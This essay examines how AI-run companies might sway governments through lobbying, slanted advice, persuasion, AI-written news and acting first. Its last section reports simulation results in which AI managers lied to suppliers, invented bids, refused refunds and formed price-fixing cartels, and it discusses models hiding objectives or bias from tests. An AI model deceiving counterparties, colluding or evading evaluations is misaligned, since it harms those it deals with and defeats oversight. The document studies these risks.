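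The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers people and companies that do political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or other foreign principal. Lobbyists for foreign businesses can often register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 instead. An American firm could not escape the 1938 act just by giving the work to an AI, because the firm would be the agent. A foreign company whose own AI wrote to Congress from a server abroad might have no agent in the country to register.

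In each case a regulator can still fine the company, because it is a legal person. Punishing anyone more severely is harder, because serious campaign finance offences and bribery depend on what someone knew or intended, and prosecutors normally prove a company's knowledge through its employees. If an AI offered an official's relative a well-paid job in return for a licence, and no human at the company knew, it is unclear whose knowledge or intent a court would consider.

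Companies can also hide where money comes from, with or without AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the super PAC's network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. An AI manager could set up such companies quickly and keep track of hundreds of them. The A-corp certificate would help investigators trace the donations to a company's owners.

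Canada avoids part of the problem by letting only citizens and permanent residents donate to federal parties and candidates, so no company can donate, whether a person or an AI runs it. Companies can still lobby and, within limits, pay for some election advertising of their own. The United States could fully copy this only if the Supreme Court changed its view of corporate speech, or if lawmakers used company law to remove companies' power to spend on politics. A smaller reform would require a named person to approve every political payment and lobbying campaign. This would make clear who was responsible for each decision, provided that the person reviewed what they approved.

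### What would autonomy add?

A human-led company can buy the same AI tools as an AI-run one, and so can its opponents. Suppose two firms want opposite rulings from a government, each worth $8 million to the firm that wins, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total lobbying effort. In the standard economic model of such a contest, each spends $2 million and the odds are even. If AI halves the price of effort for both, each still spends $2 million but gets twice as much lobbying for it, so the odds stay even.

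If only one firm has the cheaper tools, its chance of winning rises to two in three. If its effort costs a tenth as much as its rival's, it wins ten times out of eleven. A firm that controlled the best models, or had far more compute than the officials and campaigners it faced, could keep such an advantage for a while.

Cheap tools might even help the losers in Olson's example, because someone who would never spend a week fighting over $20 might let an AI assistant file an objection. Nay thought that AI could make some kinds of influence more affordable for individuals and non-profits, though he added that campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model can write. If officials receive too many letters to read, they may also rely more on people they already know, and money helps buy those connections.

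Opposing lobbying efforts are also less likely to cancel out when one side is missing. Many of the people who lose from a trade restriction live in the target country. They cannot vote in the country that imposes it, and in the United States they cannot spend on elections either. A domestic company such as Nvidia may defend their interests, but only while it still has sales to protect. Secrecy has a similar effect, because opponents cannot respond to a draft they haven't seen.

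Autonomy would matter most on small questions. A human-led firm lobbies on only some issues because its executives have limited time and don't want to be embarrassed. An AI-run firm could follow every licence, tariff code and technical standard that affected it, and lobby on matters too minor for anyone else to notice. If each export restriction adds slightly to the risk of war, as in the earlier example of five firms, a government could adopt dozens of them without any public debate about their combined risk.

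But an AI-run firm would lack some of what makes companies persuasive. It might employ few people, and politicians listen to employers partly because their workers vote. After the 2026 elections, candidates might also not want to be known as an AI-run company's choice. The firm would therefore have good reason to work through human lobbyists, trade associations and companies with ordinary names.

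## Could AI-run firms shape what governments believe?

Lobbying and donations mainly influence what officials want. A firm can also change what officials believe, even if it shares no interest with them. A minister who cares only about the country's safety may order an export ban, or prepare for war, because a company has exaggerated a threat. The English government similarly depended on trading companies with a stake in the dispute for its account of the killings at Amboyna. Conflict means war in the models below and mostly trade restrictions in the present-day cases.

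### What a biased adviser can tell a leader

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert with different aims, when the expert faces no direct penalty for lying and nobody can check the expert's claims. The further the expert's aims are from the decision-maker's, the less the decision-maker can learn.

Suppose a threat can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The leader wants a response that matches the threat, and the expert always wants one that is 5 points stronger. If the leader believed exact figures, the expert would inflate them, so the leader can't rely on them. If each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants, the expert can credibly say only whether the threat is below about 13, between 13 and 47, or above 47. The top band is the widest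 because an expert who exaggerates is least believable about high threats. If the expert wants a response at least 25 points stronger than the leader does, the leader learns nothing.

*War as an Internal Information Problem*, a draft paper by Davis (2021), applies this result to an intelligence agency with a political bias towards war. The leader has no such bias but depends on the agency to learn how strong their own country is. The example below simplifies Davis's model and uses a company as the adviser. North and South dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10.

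| | North is strong | North is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| North's chance of winning a war | 70% | 40% |
| What North gets from war, on average | 60 | 30 |
| The most that South would concede to avoid war | 80 | 50 |

If North's leader demands 50, South will agree whether or not North is strong. If the leader demands 80, South will agree if North is strong and fight if North is weaker.

The leader relies on a drone maker whose AI system analyses the army's readiness. The drone maker would profit from a war, so it reports that North is strong whatever the data show. The leader knows this and ignores the report, but then has to choose a demand without knowing whether North is strong. If the odds that it is are even, demanding 80 brings an average of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55, which is better than a certain 50. The leader therefore demands 80, and the countries go to war half the time. With an honest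 adviser, North would get 80 or 50, an average of 65, and there would never be a war.

The damage in this example comes from information the leader lacks, not from deception, so scepticism alone can't repair it. A leader who thought North only 30% likely to be strong would demand 50 and keep the peace, but North would then give up 30 whenever it was actually strong.

In Davis's version, the rival state knows North's strength better than North's own leader does. Davis acknowledges that this is odd, but he assumes it to show that ignorance about one's own side can be enough to cause a war.

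Another version of the example adds an exporter that has the same data, sells its goods in South and would lose that market in a war. The leader announces that North will demand 80 only if both companies report that it is strong. When North is weaker, the exporter says so, and the drone maker can't start a war by disagreeing. When North is strong, the exporter has no reason to lie, because South will give way peacefully. North gets its average of 65 even though both companies act in their own interest.

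This works only if the exporter cares about nothing except peace. If it also wanted to please its customers in South, it would always report that North was weak, and the leader would have to gamble again. Consulting a second drone maker would not help, but evidence that the leader could check would solve the problem. An exporter able to prove that North was weaker would always do so, and if it offered no proof, the leader could conclude that North was strong.

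### Myths that several interests share

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder examined what happens when many advisers gain from a government believing the same story. He asked why great powers such as imperial Germany and Japan expanded until they provoked coalitions that defeated them. He began with groups that had a concentrated interest in expansion, including armed services, colonial officials and some industries. These groups also knew more about foreign affairs than the taxpayers who bore the cost. They spread what Snyder called strategic myths, such as the idea that conquest would bring security, or that a dangerous enemy would back down if threatened.

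Usually no group could direct the state alone, so the groups supported one another's projects, a practice known as logrolling. In Germany before 1914, the navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which hurt Russia, and the army wanted plans for a rapid offensive. Each group got much of what it asked for, and Germany made more enemies than any of them had intended. Some leaders also came to believe the myths.

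Fareed Zakaria objected in a 1992 review essay that Snyder gave too little weight to international pressures. A state among powerful rivals may have good reasons to expand, and a belief that led to disaster may have been a sensible guess at the time. The fact that a group gained from a belief doesn't show that the belief was a myth.

AI companies now disagree too openly about chips to form a coalition like Germany's. But a model developer that wanted an export ban, a data centre builder that wanted public land and a drone maker that wanted orders could all claim that their country was about to lose an AI race. None would have much reason to question the others' evidence. This is an inference from Snyder's theory, and the companies' claim might be true.

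### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. A conversation of about nine minutes moved people's views by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. For one model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

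The models persuaded people best when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second AI model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using its picks raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a leading commercial model of the time.

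Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, but almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones.

Newer models have also persuaded people more effectively than human campaigners. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, AI conversations raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation ran to seven turns, so the extra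 attention may explain some of the difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives a closer comparison, because both the people and the AI systems argued in typed conversations. The AI was more persuasive, even though the human persuaders had time to prepare and some competed for a £1,000 prize.

Changing people's minds differs from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 British adults and found that a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying more facts changed attitudes but did not increase signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. A firm that wanted to flood a legislature with petitions would therefore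 need different methods from one that wanted to change a minister's mind.

The researchers paid members of the public to take part in these experiments. Outside a survey, few people may want a long political argument with a chatbot. Ministers and their staff may also be harder to persuade, since they have colleagues to consult and often know the subject. But an official who uses an AI system at work may talk to it for hours every day without thinking of it as a campaigner.

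An AI adviser may persuade people without being told to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that simply gave people relevant facts and counterarguments reduced their belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade them. This is encouraging when the facts are right and fairly chosen, but it also suggests that a supplier could influence a government just by selecting which true facts its system reports. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people who used a biased model shifted how they would divide public money towards the model's bias, regardless of their party and mostly without noticing.

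### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that criticised Anthropic's draft bill, received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and asked him some loaded questions. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies.

In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent. The site had published 94 articles in under four months, and detection software classified all but three as wholly or partly AI-generated. The site's public code included a button for generating a story draft and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The operators published 42 articles that the site's automated reviewer had marked as needing revision. About 15% of the articles dealt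 with AI, and these attacked Anthropic, states that regulated AI, and AI safety campaigners.

Barnett later cited this as a documented case of an AI company apparently funding a site to discredit its critics. There is strong evidence that AI wrote the articles but only indirect evidence that an AI company funded the site. Johnston noticed that the president of a public relations firm, Novus, had shared the site's articles and appeared in one as a source. One of Novus's listed clients is the consulting firm Targeted Victory, whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund. Johnston found no record of a payment. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the links to OpenAI circumstantial. OpenAI says it has never given money to a super PAC and that its president's donations were personal, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Distances Itself From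 Cofounder’s Political Donations*.

The site also failed as propaganda. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site had almost no readers and stopped publishing after Johnston exposed it. OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from it.

Its intended audience may have included AI systems as well as people. Johnston found files that invited AI companies' software to collect the articles, which could then influence chatbots' answers. Other sites have influenced chatbots. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers were drawing on fake local news sites of unknown origin, while Google's products avoided promoting them. An official could therefore receive a planted story from a chatbot whose maker had no part in planting it.

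A campaign over chip exports was more closely related to conflict between states. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of advanced chips to China. The similarities suggest coordination but don't show who organised it. Critics of the AI industry also fund news coverage. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes a fellowship programme that places journalists with news organisations. Some supporters of faster AI development believe the programme biases coverage.

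### When a government buys its analysis

Public bodies are exploring the use of language models to simulate policies, analyse legislation and draft alternative budgets. No government is known to have entered a conflict because an AI supplier slanted a threat assessment.

Governments' dependence on AI companies for knowledge about AI itself is better documented. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that companies first use their most advanced systems internally, and that outsiders know very little about how they use them. A minister who wants to know how dangerous the next models will be, or how far ahead of China's they are, has to rely partly on companies that sell models or want export controls.

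Accusations against foreign competitors raise the same difficulty. Much of the evidence that Chinese developers trained their models on Claude's output is presumably in Anthropic's own usage records. The accusation may well be true, but a government that can't inspect those records must take much of it on trust.

Governments could come to depend on an AI-run supplier in a new way, though this is conjecture. The same AI system might set the company's strategy and write the assessments it sold to the government, and it could exaggerate without being told to. Hackenburg's team selected the replies of two freely available models, one small and one large, for persuasiveness, and the share of false claims rose by about 2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods. Similarly, if a supplier trained its system on which reports led to renewed contracts, the system might learn to write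 alarming ones. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and treat some AI systems as centres of power in their own right, partly because these systems shape what governments and citizens know. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test whether the systems would favour their makers.

### Better sources, better staff, better tests

A government can protect itself by taking advice from firms with opposing interests and insisting on evidence that its own staff can check. Consulting two suppliers would help little if both profited from alarm, as two sellers of sovereign AI might. Even suppliers with different interests can make the same errors, for example if their products are built on the same model. If the treasury, the defence ministry and the intelligence service all bought such products, they might mistake one error for three independent opinions.

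Telling officials about a supplier's interests should make them more cautious. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT was less persuasive after a warning that its training data favoured the other party. But people who discount a biased source may also reject what it gets right. Davis speculates that Donald Trump may have had a strategic reason in his first term to ignore advisers who didn't share his aims, but that this difference in aims may still have raised the risk of war.

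A government's own experts could judge suppliers' claims without having a product to sell. The British government's AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on both of Hackenburg's studies, has some of this expertise. But public employees aren't automatically neutral. The biased adviser in Davis's model is a government agency, and armies and navies spread some of the myths Snyder describes.

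In-house experts also need access to the companies' systems. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might share information about their internal systems in exchange for energy and help with security. Under such a deal, a company could withhold information whenever it wanted a favour. Barnett's proposals avoid this by requiring companies to report their systems' capabilities and any incidents. He also suggests outside audits and permanent inspectors, like those the American nuclear regulator keeps at power plants.

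Governments could also test whether a model favours its supplier. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* gave every model the same questions and spending categories, so that differences in the answers would come from the models. A government could give one model the same intelligence file several times, changing only which company would profit from a strong response. If the model rated the threat as more serious whenever its supplier stood to profit, officials would have evidence of bias. But a capable model might recognise the test and avoid showing bias until it was over. Checking its past forecasts against events would help with routine questions, but wars are too rare to provide much of a record.

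More thorough checks require access to the model's internal workings. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only question the model from outside, as most government customers would, failed.

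## Could AI-run firms commit a government by acting first?

Lobbying and slanted advice still leave the final decision with officials. A company can also act before they have decided anything, so that they must either defend what it has done or pay for a retreat. Conflict here means armed attack or the threat of one, except where smuggled chips are concerned. The mechanism has four steps:

1. A firm puts something valuable in a contested place, or makes a promise to people there.
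2. A rival state threatens it.
3. The home government decides that abandoning the firm would cost more than supporting it, in money, lost services or a reputation for weakness.
4. The rival responds to that support, and the dispute is now between two states.

A firm can draw a government into a war that nobody at the firm wants by taking the first step without considering the harm that later steps would do.

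### The turbulent frontier

In the early and middle nineteenth century, many British politicians thought the empire was too expensive and wanted colonies to pay their own way, yet the empire kept growing. *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960), by the historian John S. Galbraith, attributes this growth partly to governors in India, Malaya and South Africa, who annexed land to end disorder just beyond their borders and then faced more disorder beyond the new borders.

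Galbraith notes that even governors-general struggled to control aggressive subordinates. The politician Richard Cobden blamed the Burmese war of 1852 on a naval officer, Commodore Lambert, who he said had disobeyed instructions. The quarrel began when two British ship's captains complained that officials in Rangoon had extorted money from them, and it ended with Britain annexing Lower Burma.

Ministers could refuse to go along. After the governor of the Cape Colony annexed land in 1835, the colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, told him to give it up, and Britain withdrew. But the border stayed violent, and a later governor annexed the land again in 1847.

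These men were officials with troops and some authority to speak for the Crown. A modern firm has neither, so its government can disown it more easily. The closer parallel is that protecting one exposed asset can lead to protecting others. A government that agrees to protect a data centre abroad may find that it also has to protect the power supply and cables the centre needs.

### Take a little, then stop

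The political scientist Dan Altman studies the fait accompli between states. His book *Taking Territory*, which the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises, argues that states once started wars to conquer large territories but now more often seize a small area and then try to avoid war. According to the bookseller Sanctum Books, it draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. In an earlier study, which War on the Rocks describes, Altman found that seizing territory worked better than threatening the other side to make it hand territory over. A threatened state can refuse and keep its land, but after a seizure it has to fight, or at least risk fighting, to get the land back.

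A fait accompli can involve something other than land. War on the Rocks gives the example of Egypt nationalising the Suez Canal in 1956. Britain and France invaded about three months later, then withdrew under American pressure. The canal company's loss helped bring both governments into the war, but they had other reasons, including their oil supplies, and the British government was the company's largest shareholder.

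In slides posted by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman judged that a miscalculated fait accompli was probably the most likely path to an American war with Russia or China. The danger is that one side wrongly expects the other to accept the change. A firm could misjudge the rival state in this way, and could also wrongly expect its own government to support it. Without that support, the firm would lose whatever it had put in place, because it has no army.

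### Why protection encourages risk

Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes more risk because others will bear part of the loss. Suppose a firm can either earn $2 billion from a data centre at home or spend $10 billion on a site near a hostile state and make a $4 billion profit if nothing goes wrong. There is an even chance that the hostile state will threaten the site, and without help the firm would then lose all $10 billion. On average, building abroad would lose $3 billion (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3), so the firm builds at home.

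Now suppose the home government can save the site by sending warships. This costs $2 billion and brings a 1% chance of a war that would cost the country $500 billion, which adds an expected cost of $5 billion. The total of $7 billion is less than the value of the site, so the government will defend the site once it exists. The firm can foresee this, so it builds abroad and earns $4 billion, if we ignore the small chance that a war destroys the site anyway.

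The defence costs the public an average of 0.5 × 7 = $3.5 billion. This leaves the country as a whole with $0.5 billion, when it could have had $2 billion from the site at home.

The government could announce in advance that it will never send the ships. The firm would have little reason to believe this, because the government would lose less by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Charging the firm $3.5 billion before it builds would work better, since the foreign site would then bring it only $0.5 billion. Charging only for the ships, which cost $1 billion on average, would not be enough, because the firm would still make $3 billion abroad. The charge has to include the risk of war, which is the hardest part to estimate.

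Protection can also pay for itself by deterring threats. If a firm promise of defence cut the chance of a threat from one in two to one in ten, the average cost to the public would fall to $0.7 billion, and the country would do better with the site abroad. This is the argument for the policy that Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. She wants the United States to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. She would keep it vague which companies count, and would respond with decisive force the first time the policy is tested. She also suggests that the government could act as a backup insurer if ordinary insurance doesn't cover acts of war.

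The United States has already offered shipping companies something similar. In March 2026 a federal agency pledged $20 billion to reinsure vessels in the Gulf during the war with Iran. By May it was unclear whether the agency had covered any ship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DFC Shipping Reinsurance Facility* (2026). Shippers were also reluctant to put crews in danger, even with insurance. An automated data centre has hardly any staff, so its owner would lack that reason for caution.

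### Data centres in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 has tested parts of the mechanism. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banking, payment and other services failed. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure, the shared computers that companies and governments rent.

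On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran that held pay records for Iran's army and its Revolutionary Guards, who run much of the country's missile programme. The United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's strikes, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The Guards also published a list of 29 technology sites they planned to hit.

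At the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened 18 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, accusing them of helping the American military identify targets. The Guards advised the companies' employees to leave work to save their lives. A White House official answered that American forces were ready and had already cut Iranian missile and drone attacks by 90%, as Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran* (2026) reports.

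A ceasefire followed but broke down in July, and the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNN reports that satellite images showed extensive damage. In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

The United States was already fighting when Iran attacked the data centres, so none of this shows data centres drawing a government into war. When American bombing resumed in July, the military said its purpose was to protect shipping (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).

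The state may instead have put the companies in danger. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made the Gulf's data centres a test of loyalty. The Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei before they could buy American chips. According to the article, the American military then used the same commercial cloud for its operations. It is unclear whether the military used the buildings that Iran hit, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether it did. A researcher at Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its American ties.

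A company's exposed assets abroad can also restrain its home government. On 30 November, Cook (2026) reported in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* that Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had threatened data centres in the region if the White House ordered new strikes. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said. A company with billions of dollars invested in Abu Dhabi has good reason to ask Washington not to order those strikes.

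Without a government guarantee, the risk of attack also deters companies. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), the head of the American power company Constellation asked who would insure a $20 billion site that a $5,000 drone could destroy. MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that by September OpenAI still had not signed a lease at the vast complex planned for Abu Dhabi. A government promise to defend such sites or compensate their owners would weaken this deterrent.

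### Cables, chip factories and smuggled chips

The Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026) explains that Iran's threats extend to the cables that carry the region's internet traffic. Closing the region's two choke points, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, at the same time would be "a globally disruptive event", the network analyst Doug Madory said in an article quoted by Fortune (2026). Because many countries share a cable, an attack on one could give several governments a grievance, but each might wait for another to respond.

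In Taiwan, companies' ability to commit a government depends more on who needs the chip factories than on who owns them. Taiwanese companies own most of the island's advanced chip factories and built them over decades, so no American firm could surprise Washington with them. But the more American companies rely on those factories, the more the United States would lose by letting China take the island, which is why some Taiwanese call the factories a "silicon shield". An AI-run firm could add to this dependence just by signing long contracts for Taiwanese chips.

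Smugglers of restricted chips present a fait accompli to the exporting country rather than to a foreign one. Once the chips reach China, American officials can punish the sellers but can't bring the chips back. They can also tighten rules for the countries that chips pass through, but this can start a dispute with governments that had no part in the smuggling. The seller keeps its profit unless investigators catch it. An AI-run reseller might make itself harder to catch by splitting its orders among dozens of small companies, although this is conjecture.

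### Starlink in Ukraine

The best documented case of a company's operating decisions affecting a war involves human managers. Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, which has carried much of Ukraine's military communications since 2022. In September 2022, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage over part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, according to three people cited in Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Drone video cut out, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops stalled. SpaceX disputes the report, according to Particle News' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

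Reuters (2025) found that Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon but learned little about the cause of the outage. Reuters could not establish whether anyone in the American government discussed it with Musk afterwards.

If the report is right, the company held back its own government's ally. In a separate incident that month, Musk refused to provide coverage for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. A firm that acts without the consent of the governments concerned can therefore reduce the risk of escalation as well as raise it.

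In February 2026, by contrast, SpaceX helped Ukraine. Russian forces had been fitting Starlink terminals to drones, and Ukraine's defence minister asked the company to stop them. SpaceX switched off every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list approved by the defence ministry. The Star (2026) reported signs of fewer Russian assaults and some retreats, but cautioned that it was early to judge. The Institute for the Study of War found that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines.

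In October 2026 someone restricted Ukraine's use of Starshield, SpaceX's network for government customers, and reporters disagreed about who. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) traced the order to the White House. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed it to Musk. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. An enemy would have the same difficulty telling a company's decision from its government's, and might retaliate against the government for something the company did alone.

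### What AI managers would change

AI managers could act faster than officials can review their decisions, which would matter most for decisions that can be carried out quickly. A data centre takes months or years to build, however quickly someone approves it. But an AI-run cloud company could promise a foreign ministry extra compute in a crisis, or cut off a hostile army's access, within minutes, and its home government might first hear about the decision from the foreign government affected.

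A site with few staff also changes the third step of the mechanism. Governments often station small forces abroad as tripwires, because their deaths in an attack would make it hard for the government to stay out. Altman's slides describe tripwires as often the best way to deter a fait accompli, and give West Berlin as a precedent. An almost empty data centre makes a poor tripwire because its government has fewer citizens to rescue or avenge, and can more easily treat an attack as a matter for insurers.

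An attacker can make the same calculation, so automated sites may attract more attacks, each less likely to start a war. There are two exceptions. If people at home depend on a site for banking or hospital records, their government will care about it even if nobody works there. And if the firm persuades its government to send soldiers to guard the site, the soldiers become the tripwire it lacked. Altman warns that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation.

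### Which acts need permission

A company can surprise its government only with acts that don't need the government's permission. The table lists what different acts require, inferred from the cases above.

| Act | What the firm needs | Who could stop it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Build a data centre or factory abroad | Land, electricity, equipment and time | The host state, and the home state if the chips need an export licence |
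| Connect a cable or power line to another country | Ships or pylons, and permission to land or cross the border | The governments at each end |
| Move chips past export rules | The chips, and buyers or middlemen willing to hide where they go | Suppliers and customs officers, if they notice |
| Promise supplies or services to a foreign government | A contract | The owners, if they have to approve it |
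| Switch an existing service on or off | Control of the network | Usually nobody, unless a law or contract gives a government a say |

The need for large data centres and advanced chips considerably limits a firm's ability to commit a government by acting first. No firm can build a large data centre in secret, and the UAE spent years persuading American officials to let it buy the best chips. A government that licenses those chips can therefore refuse, or make the firm pay for the risk, before there is anything to defend. The host state can also expel the firm or seize the site. Rulers could also object to the East India Company, but it had soldiers to overrule them.

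A firm has more freedom when it controls an existing service, because the host state consented long ago and the equipment is already in place. A government can limit this freedom by writing conditions into its contracts or keeping a second supplier. NATO militaries are now looking for alternatives to Starlink because of Musk's limits on its use, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026).

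## How do AI managers behave when rule-breaking or escalation pays?

In simulated businesses, AI managers have lied to suppliers and fixed prices with competitors, though how often depends heavily on the model. In simulated crises, models playing national leaders have used nuclear weapons. In this section, "conflict" means simulated military escalation, and the business experiments involve no states.

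An AI manager might behave badly because its owner ordered it to, because its owner asked only for profit and misconduct turned out to be profitable, or because training gave it goals that nobody intended. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI's aims emerge from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls or observes the mixture. The remedy depends on the cause. A government can punish owners who give harmful orders and fine firms until misconduct is no longer profitable, but only someone who can retrain or replace the model can change what it learned in training.

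### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Andon instructs the model to maximise profit and tells it that only its final bank balance counts. In a multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon scores each one separately.

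These instructions don't tell the model to cheat, so the test mainly measures what models do under pressure to make a profit. BusinessDay describes a blunter version, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. An owner who gave that instruction would share the blame for the result.

The table shows what Andon found in six models that it tested between May and September 2026.

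| Model | Price-fixing | Deceit and other misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation | Little or none |
| Claude Fable 5 | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the same simulation | Invented a competing offer; planned to make a competitor dependent on it |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games | Invented supplier bids; ignored refund requests |
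| Claude Opus 5.5 | None; considered and rejected it about 30 times | Invented price histories; refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |

The models had similar goals and opportunities, so training probably explains most of the differences between them. But the samples are small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally prone to form cartels, chance would produce a gap as wide as 9 to 4 about one time in ten.

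Newer models from the same company haven't always behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as a step forward in conduct. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Fable 5 as partly returning to the deception and power-seeking of earlier models. An owner who upgrades a company's AI manager could therefore unintentionally change how the company treats its suppliers and competitors.

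Fable 5's written reasoning shows how it got around its own objections. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor, which it thought could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon speculates that the model's limits depend less on how much harm an act does than on how easily someone could detect it. If that is right, the refusal is a poor guide to how the model would behave in politics, where a misleading briefing is harder to detect than a false insurance claim.

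Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Opus 5.5 got a lower price by lying. The model was paying $1.35 each for soft drinks, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

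But models could succeed without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average balance of any model. Fable 5 formed more cartels than Opus 4.8 but finished behind it in the Arena, while Opus 5.5 avoided cartels and earned less than Opus 5, which had joined them in every game. These results don't settle whether honest AI managers would lose out to dishonest ones.

The cartels sometimes broke down. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Opus 5 also broke agreements with other models. Firms whose AI managers broke agreements like this would struggle to keep a truce over chips or markets.

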